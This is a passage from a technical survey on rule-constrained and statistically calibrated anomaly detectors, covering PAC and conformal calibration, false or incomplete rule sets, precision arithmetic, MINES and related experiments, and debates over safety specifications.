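| Dataset | "Anomalies" | Relaxed limit | The two measured error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photos | bald people | 15% | 10% and 12% |
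| Census | people with high incomes | 25% | 20% and 23% |
| Marketing calls | successful calls | 35% | 26% and 27% |

Without PAC-Wrap, one of DevNet's two error rates was at least 45% on each dataset. PAC-Wrap made the errors more balanced, but it could not make a weak detector accurate. It uses the calibration scores to choose the limit, so every limit it tries adds a chance of failure. If it tries four limits, each with a 10% chance of failure, the total chance of failure is at most 40% and probably much lower.

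In a separate test with handwritten digits, an older conformal method exceeded its 5% limit in nearly half of 300 trials, as expected, because its guarantee holds only on average. PAC-Wrap exceeded the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

The guarantee on misses assumes that future anomalies come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If engineers calibrate on 59 leaking valves, the guarantee does not bound how often the detector will miss a blocked pipe.

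### Current statistical methods

When anomalies are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 10 of 10,000 records are anomalies, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore derives upper bounds on the share of flagged records that are normal.

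New data may not be exchangeable with the calibration data, for example because a machine has aged since calibration. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software package that can weight calibration records to account for such a shift. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) gives an example from a public particle-physics dataset. Researchers calibrated a detector on one energy range and applied it to another, where it raised more false alarms than the target allowed. Weighting the calibration data by an estimate of how the two ranges differ corrected the problem. The researchers could measure the false alarms because the dataset labels the normal events, but operators usually do not have such labels.

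*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) combines statistical calibration with robustness proofs. It replaces a proof that takes a lot of computation with a test that takes little, and uses conformal calibration to limit how often the test wrongly approves an input as robust. This limit holds on average across inputs, so it doesn't guarantee that the test is right about any particular one.

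### What each check needs and what voids it

| Check | What it needs | What it guarantees | What voids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver or bound propagation | the network's weights, a threshold and a region | the verdict for every input in the region | retraining, a new threshold, rounding errors or a bug in the verifier |
| Lipschitz bound | a limit on how fast the score can change | no change below a computed size reverses the verdict | retraining or a new threshold |
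| Randomised smoothing | many noisy copies of each input | the same, with high probability | retraining, a new threshold or using the detector without smoothing |
| Conformal calibration | normal records not used in training | a limit on false alarms, averaged over calibration sets | a change in normal behaviour, or retraining without recalibration |
| PAC calibration for false alarms | independent normal records not used in training | a limit on the long-run rate, with a stated confidence | the same |
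| PAC calibration for misses | independent labelled anomalies not used in training | a limit on misses of similar anomalies, with a stated confidence | new kinds of anomaly, or retraining without recalibration |

Engineers who use both kinds of check should calibrate the detector before proving robustness, because changing the threshold invalidates any earlier proof. In the two-input example, raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 halves the largest change that the detector is guaranteed to withstand, from one third to one sixth.

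## What a guarantee is worth when the rules are incomplete or wrong

A network can obey its rules on every input and still be a poor detector, because the rules may permit anomalies or forbid normal behaviour. Research on constrained networks usually assumes that the rules never forbid normal behaviour. Hoernle and colleagues assume that every record the real process can produce satisfies the formula, and Katzke and colleagues attach a similar condition to their guarantee. Giunchiglia and colleagues build the assumption into their definition of constraints, which "delimit" the outputs that can meaningfully go with an input. But the rules people write for a real plant may forbid some of its normal behaviour.

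### Normal cases and permitted cases

Let N be the set of normal cases, meaning those a well-informed operator would not want flagged. Let S be the set of cases the rules permit. Suppose a detector flags everything outside S and uses a learned score for everything inside it.

| | Inside S (permitted) | Outside S (breaks a rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | the learned score decides | certain false alarm |
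| Anomalous | the learned score decides | certain detection |

If N lies within S, the rules are true of all normal cases, so every violation is a genuine anomaly. The rules may still be incomplete, because S can also contain anomalies, and the guarantee does not cover those. If N does not lie within S, at least one rule is false of some normal case, and the mechanism that guarantees detections also guarantees a false alarm on that case.

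The rule that a running pump has a flow between 2 and 5 can have both problems. A clogged filter that reduces the flow from 4 to 2.5 is an anomaly, but the reading still satisfies the rule. If the plant later installs a larger pump that normally delivers 6, the rule becomes false. An autoencoder whose last layer enforces the rule cannot output a flow above 5, so its error on a normal reading of 6 is at least 1, and any threshold below 1 makes every such reading raise an alarm. Retraining on new data would help an ordinary autoencoder but not this one, because the last layer imposes the old limit whatever the weights are.

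Adding a rule can only shrink S, so it keeps every certain detection but also every certain false alarm. If fifty rules are each false for 0.1% of normal cases, up to 5% of normal cases can violate at least one of them. Adding many plausible rules to make a rule set complete may therefore make it much less accurate.

A real anomaly also may not be the kind of event the operator is looking for. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), a study of a water-treatment testbed, notes that its rule-based detectors cannot distinguish violations caused by attacks from those with natural causes.

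All of this assumes that the system reads the propositions correctly, but it may have learned a shortcut instead. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) analyses this problem, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) try to prevent it in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*.

### A million records

Suppose a detector receives a million records, 1% of which are anomalous, and 30% of the anomalies break a rule. The rules are guaranteed to catch those 3,000 anomalies and leave the other 7,000 to the learned score. If the rules hold for all normal records, they cause no false alarms. But if 0.5% of the 990,000 normal records break a rule, the rules are also guaranteed to cause 4,950 false alarms. Only 3,000 of the 7,950 records that break a rule are then anomalies, a precision of about 38%.

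In general, if a share a of records is anomalous, the rules catch a share c of the anomalies, and they are false of a share v of normal records, the precision of the rules is

ac / (ac + (1 − a)v).

With a = 1% and c = 30%, false alarms outnumber detections once v exceeds about 0.3%. Precision falls further when anomalies are rarer. If only 0.1% of records were anomalous, it would be about 6% for rules with the same c and a v of 0.5%.

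The next table adds a learned score that catches half of all anomalies, whether or not they break a rule, and flags 1% of normal records.

| Detector | Anomalies caught | Anomalies missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rules only | 3,000 | 7,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Partly false rules only | 3,000 | 7,000 | 4,950 | 38% |
| Learned score only | 5,000 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 34% |
| Learned score and true rules | 6,500 | 3,500 | 9,900 | 40% |
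| Learned score and partly false rules | 6,500 | 3,500 | about 14,800 | 31% |

True rules improve the learned detector in every respect. The partly false rules add the same 1,500 detections, but also about 4,900 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed anomaly is than a false alarm. The rules would add no detections if the learned score already caught every anomaly that breaks a rule, which is plausible if these anomalies are the most conspicuous ones. The rules would then only make likely detections certain.

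Some published rule sets cover more than 30% of the anomalies in their tests. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) tested rules mined from sensor data to detect attacks on industrial plants. The rules detected 89 attacks (74.2%) and raised 17 false alarms, about 16% of all alarms. *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection* (2026) tested hand-written rules on access to health records. On the harder of two datasets, the rules caught about 48% of the artificial anomalies, with a noticeable number of false alarms. A common learned detector, Isolation Forest, raised 79% fewer alerts but missed about 91% of the anomalies.

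### Experiments with missing rules

In *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*, Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020) varied the number of rules used to train a network. The network had to add one number to a partly filled 10 × 10 square so that the square could still be completed without repeating a number in any row or column. They trained it on 10,000 solved squares with no rules, with a penalty for breaking the row rule, or with a penalty for breaking either the row or the column rule. The row rule alone gave about half of the improvement that both rules gave together.

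Silvestri and colleagues' penalty also encouraged every entry that the rules did not visibly exclude, although some of those entries make the square impossible to complete. They acknowledge that this can teach the network something false, and rely on the solved squares to correct it. Encouraging all these entries is the same mistake as treating everything in S as normal.

Half the rules unsurprisingly gave half the benefit, because rows and columns are symmetrical. Other rule sets are much less even. *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* (2025) lists rules learned from data on computer intrusions, where one rule covers 61% of the anomalies, another covers 51%, and several cover 1% or less. On that data, losing a high-coverage rule could matter a great deal unless other rules cover the same anomalies, while losing a low-coverage rule would hardly matter.

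*MINES* (Zhang, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) measured how removing whole families of rules affects a detector of attacks on web applications. The detector, also called MINES, gives a language model a description of an application's database and of the requests that users can send, and the model proposes rules such as "a user can cancel only an order that is in the database and has been paid for". The table shows the share of attacks that the system detected in a ticket-booking application and in NiceFish, a blogging application.

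| Rules | Ticket booking | NiceFish |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.8% | 91.7% |
| Without rules linking requests to the database | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Without rules linking requests to one another | 90.8% | 83.6% |
| Without rules about the user's session | 78.0% | 75.0% |

Precision stayed at 100% throughout, as expected, because removing a true rule loses detections without creating false alarms. Even the full set of rules missed 13 of the 250 attacks on the ticket application, and the researchers had scripted all 13 by hand. The system caught every attack made by inserting abnormal values into normal logs, so a test with only these simpler attacks would have made the rules look complete.

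A network that obeys the written rules may still break rules that were left out. *Structured Tuning for Semantic Role Labeling* (2020) trained networks to identify who did what to whom in a sentence, and found that enforcing one class of rules does not necessarily reduce violations of the others. A network can still learn some of the missing rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a 1993 system that built a network from expert rules, then added units to learn more. It performed well even when the initial rules were severely incomplete, but there was no guarantee for what it learned beyond them.

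### Experiments with false rules

The rules that MINES's language model first proposed were often false. They wrongly flagged 19.7% of the normal log entries for the ticket application and 89.2% of those for NiceFish. The system therefore ran each rule on these logs and sent any violations back to the model, which had to revise or drop the rule. The final rules necessarily flagged none of these entries, because the system had discarded every rule that did.

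The better evidence comes from normal logs that the system had not used for filtering. For the ticket application, Zhang and colleagues divided 8,007 of these entries into windows of 20 and found no false alarms. If the roughly 400 windows were independent, the false-alarm rate is below about 0.75% per window with 95% confidence. That is a good result, but it is much weaker than the "almost zero" claimed in the paper's summary.

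Strict enforcement can be harmful when nobody removes the false rules. The five rules for photographs of faces, for example, helped the detector only once their weights were learned. KENN, an earlier system that adds a layer of rules to a network, also learns a weight for each one. Daniele and Serafini (2022), in *Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains*, report that KENN learns to ignore a rule that the training data contradict. *Neural Networks Enhancement with Logical Knowledge* (2020) describes KENN's rules as prior belief rather than prior knowledge.

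A rule whose weight falls to zero no longer constrains the output, so the network gains this protection against false rules by giving up the guarantee. The weight also falls only if the training data contain cases that contradict the rule. If a plant behaves differently during annual maintenance and the data don't cover that period, training will not reduce the weight of a rule that is false only during maintenance.

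Benchmarks can hide this problem. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) presents NeSySy, a program that generates rules together with matching data. In its tasks for learning with constraints, it discards or repairs every record that breaks a rule, so N always lies within S and the tasks cannot test how a method handles a false rule. Even true rules may not improve accuracy. On tasks with yes-or-no outputs, a network trained without the rules was the most accurate method tested and broke almost none of them. With enough suitable data, the main reason to enforce a rule may be the guarantee itself.

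### Judging a rule set

A rule set can pass the tests for vacuous and contradictory rules described in earlier sections and still permit anomalies or forbid normal cases, so it needs further checks.

A solver can produce cases that the rules permit, and an expert can then say whether they look normal. For the pump, it might return a case where the pump is running, the flow is 3 and the outlet valve is closed. The engineer would recognise this as impossible and add the rule that a closed valve means no flow. Solvers often return values at the edge of what a rule allows, so random permitted cases and ones far from any recorded normal case are also worth requesting. If the rules are in DNF, the expert can count the normal records under each alternative. This count would have revealed the two empty boxes in Hoernle and colleagues' experiment with eight boxes. An empty alternative may be a mistake,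 or it may describe an emergency mode that has not yet occurred, and only someone who knows the plant can tell which.

The solver can also produce cases that break exactly one rule. If the expert considers such a case normal, the rule is false. For rules that link inputs to outputs, Buleshnyi and colleagues use a solver to confirm that every input has at least one permitted output. A rule set can be consistent as a whole and still forbid every possible output for some inputs, so an error on those inputs is certain.

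Testing the rules on held-out normal data gives a bound on how often normal records violate them. If 3,000 independent normal records contain no violation, the calculation used earlier for 300 random traces gives 95% confidence that less than about 0.1% of normal records violate the rules. In the example with a million records, this allows at most 990 false alarms alongside the 3,000 detections, so the rules' precision is at least 75%. A bound of 0.01% would take about 30,000 records without a violation.

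Several things can make this bound misleading:

- The records may not be independent. A sensor that reports every second produces 3,000 readings in 50 minutes, during which the plant may never change its mode of operation.
- A rule may rarely apply. If an alarm occurs in only 30 of the 3,000 records, the data show only that the rule about acknowledging alarms fails in less than about 10% of the cases where it matters. It is therefore important to count how often each rule applies.
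- Someone may have used the same records to choose the rules. After dropping a rule because of a violation, one needs fresh records to test the others, just as LEXR needs a new batch for each formula.
- The "normal" data may contain anomalies. A violation could be a correct detection, and a filter that drops every rule with a violation would then remove a good one. Someone should look at each violation before changing the rule.

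Even a long record without false alarms is limited evidence that a detector will never raise one. The water-treatment detectors had no observed false alarms in normal operation, but their developers warned that this did not rule out future ones.

Missed anomalies show where new rules are needed. MINES missed an attack that booked seat class 5, although the only valid classes were 0 and 1. After the researchers added one line of documentation listing the valid values, the system produced the missing rule and detected the attack. *CodeAD* (2025) automates a similar process for training data. A language model writes a rule, the system sets aside the log windows that the rule classifies, and the model writes another rule for the rest. For normal windows, this continues until few remain or the rule store is full. Each new rule can be false, so the whole set needs another test on fresh normal data.

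### Why these checks cannot prove completeness

Normal data can show that a rule is false, but not that a rule is missing, because a missing rule is one that would catch anomalies the current rules permit. A sample of known anomalies can be used to estimate coverage only of similar anomalies. If the rules catch 30 of 100 randomly chosen past faults, their true coverage of such faults is probably between 21% and 40%. An expert who reviews permitted cases can overlook an anomaly, and if nobody else discovers it, it won't lead to a new rule.

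The available propositions also limit what a guarantee is worth. In the ticket application, an attacker could obtain two refunds for one order by sending the refund request again. An older system had learned from the logs that a refund must follow a query that returned the same order number, and the attack satisfied this rule. A refund is legitimate when the database lists the order as paid, but the logs did not contain that information, so the system could not have expressed this condition even with more examples.

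A solver can prove that the rules catch every fault on a given list. For a fault described by a formula F, it checks whether any case satisfies both F and all the rules. If none does, every instance of F breaks a rule. For example, it can prove that the pump rule covers every case in which a stopped pump has a positive flow. But it cannot prove that the list of faults is complete, because that would require an exact definition of N, which could itself be used as the detector.

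### The dispute over specifications

Hoernle and colleagues concede that experts may be unable to state valid rules. For example, someone may know that dogs have four legs, but it is unclear how to express this in pixels. Many photographs of dogs do not show all four legs, so a strict rule would hinder training. The researchers also concede that in an unforeseen situation a system may have to leave its permitted range to avoid something worse. They still argue that experts must define explicit boundaries so that engineers can design and test for known worst cases.

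*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) discusses a more basic criticism, that nobody knows where the rules should come from. It replies that many fields have accumulated knowledge over decades or centuries, and that learning the rules together with the perception model takes far more data and memory. The reply is most convincing for physical laws. For example, the rule that the water entering a tank must equal the water leaving it plus the change in level has very few true exceptions, and it can reveal a leak or a faulty sensor. But contaminated water satisfies this rule as well as clean water does, so even a very reliable rule can leave dangerous anomalies in S.

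A similar dispute concerns AI safety in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes giving AI systems explicit safety specifications and ranks these by ambition, from no specification at level 0 to hand-written specifications of limited properties at level 3 and beyond. It notes that writing specifications is already routine for automated controllers and often feasible for narrow-purpose AI. General-purpose assistants may need broad definitions of harm, which are much harder to formalise. By this standard, a detector for one chemical plant is among the easier cases.

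A system can combine a learned score with a few true rules, and a guarantee about those rules can be valuable even if the rest of the system's behaviour remains uncertain. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules, that nobody can make it safe for the same reason, and that a "safety-critical AI system" is therefore a logical impossibility. The premise is a good argument against claims of completeness, since engineers who could list every rule would not need a learned detector, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The paper also proves that verifying safety is coNP-complete, but solvers regularly settle problems of this kind for particular networks and formulas.

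*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a closed specification defines a fixed region that optimisation can escape, not that specifications are useless. It also cites a 2021 proof that tiny changes in a system's probabilities can change which behaviour best satisfies an infinite-horizon temporal rule, so no method can learn such behaviour with a PAC guarantee. That proof concerns systems that learn to act over unlimited time, so it does not directly apply to detectors that check finite traces.

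The point about optimisation does apply to detectors when the anomalies come from an attacker. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* notes that attacks can satisfy mined rules and still disrupt a plant. Coverage measured on accidental faults is then a poor guide to how many attacks the detector will catch, because an attacker who knows the rules can try to stay within S. In the example with a million records, the 3,000 certain detections could fall to zero.

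The rules would still limit what the attacker can do unnoticed. Suppose a vessel bursts at 12 bar and a rule requires the pressure to stay below 8. If the sensor readings are genuine, an attacker can waste water or spoil the product without breaking the rule, but cannot burst the vessel without first triggering an alarm. This rule might catch very few of the anomalies in a test set and still be the most valuable one in the system, so coverage is a poor basis for choosing which rules to enforce strictly. It makes more sense to start with rules that exclude the worst outcomes and that normal operation is very unlikely to break, and to leave doubtful rules to a weighted score.
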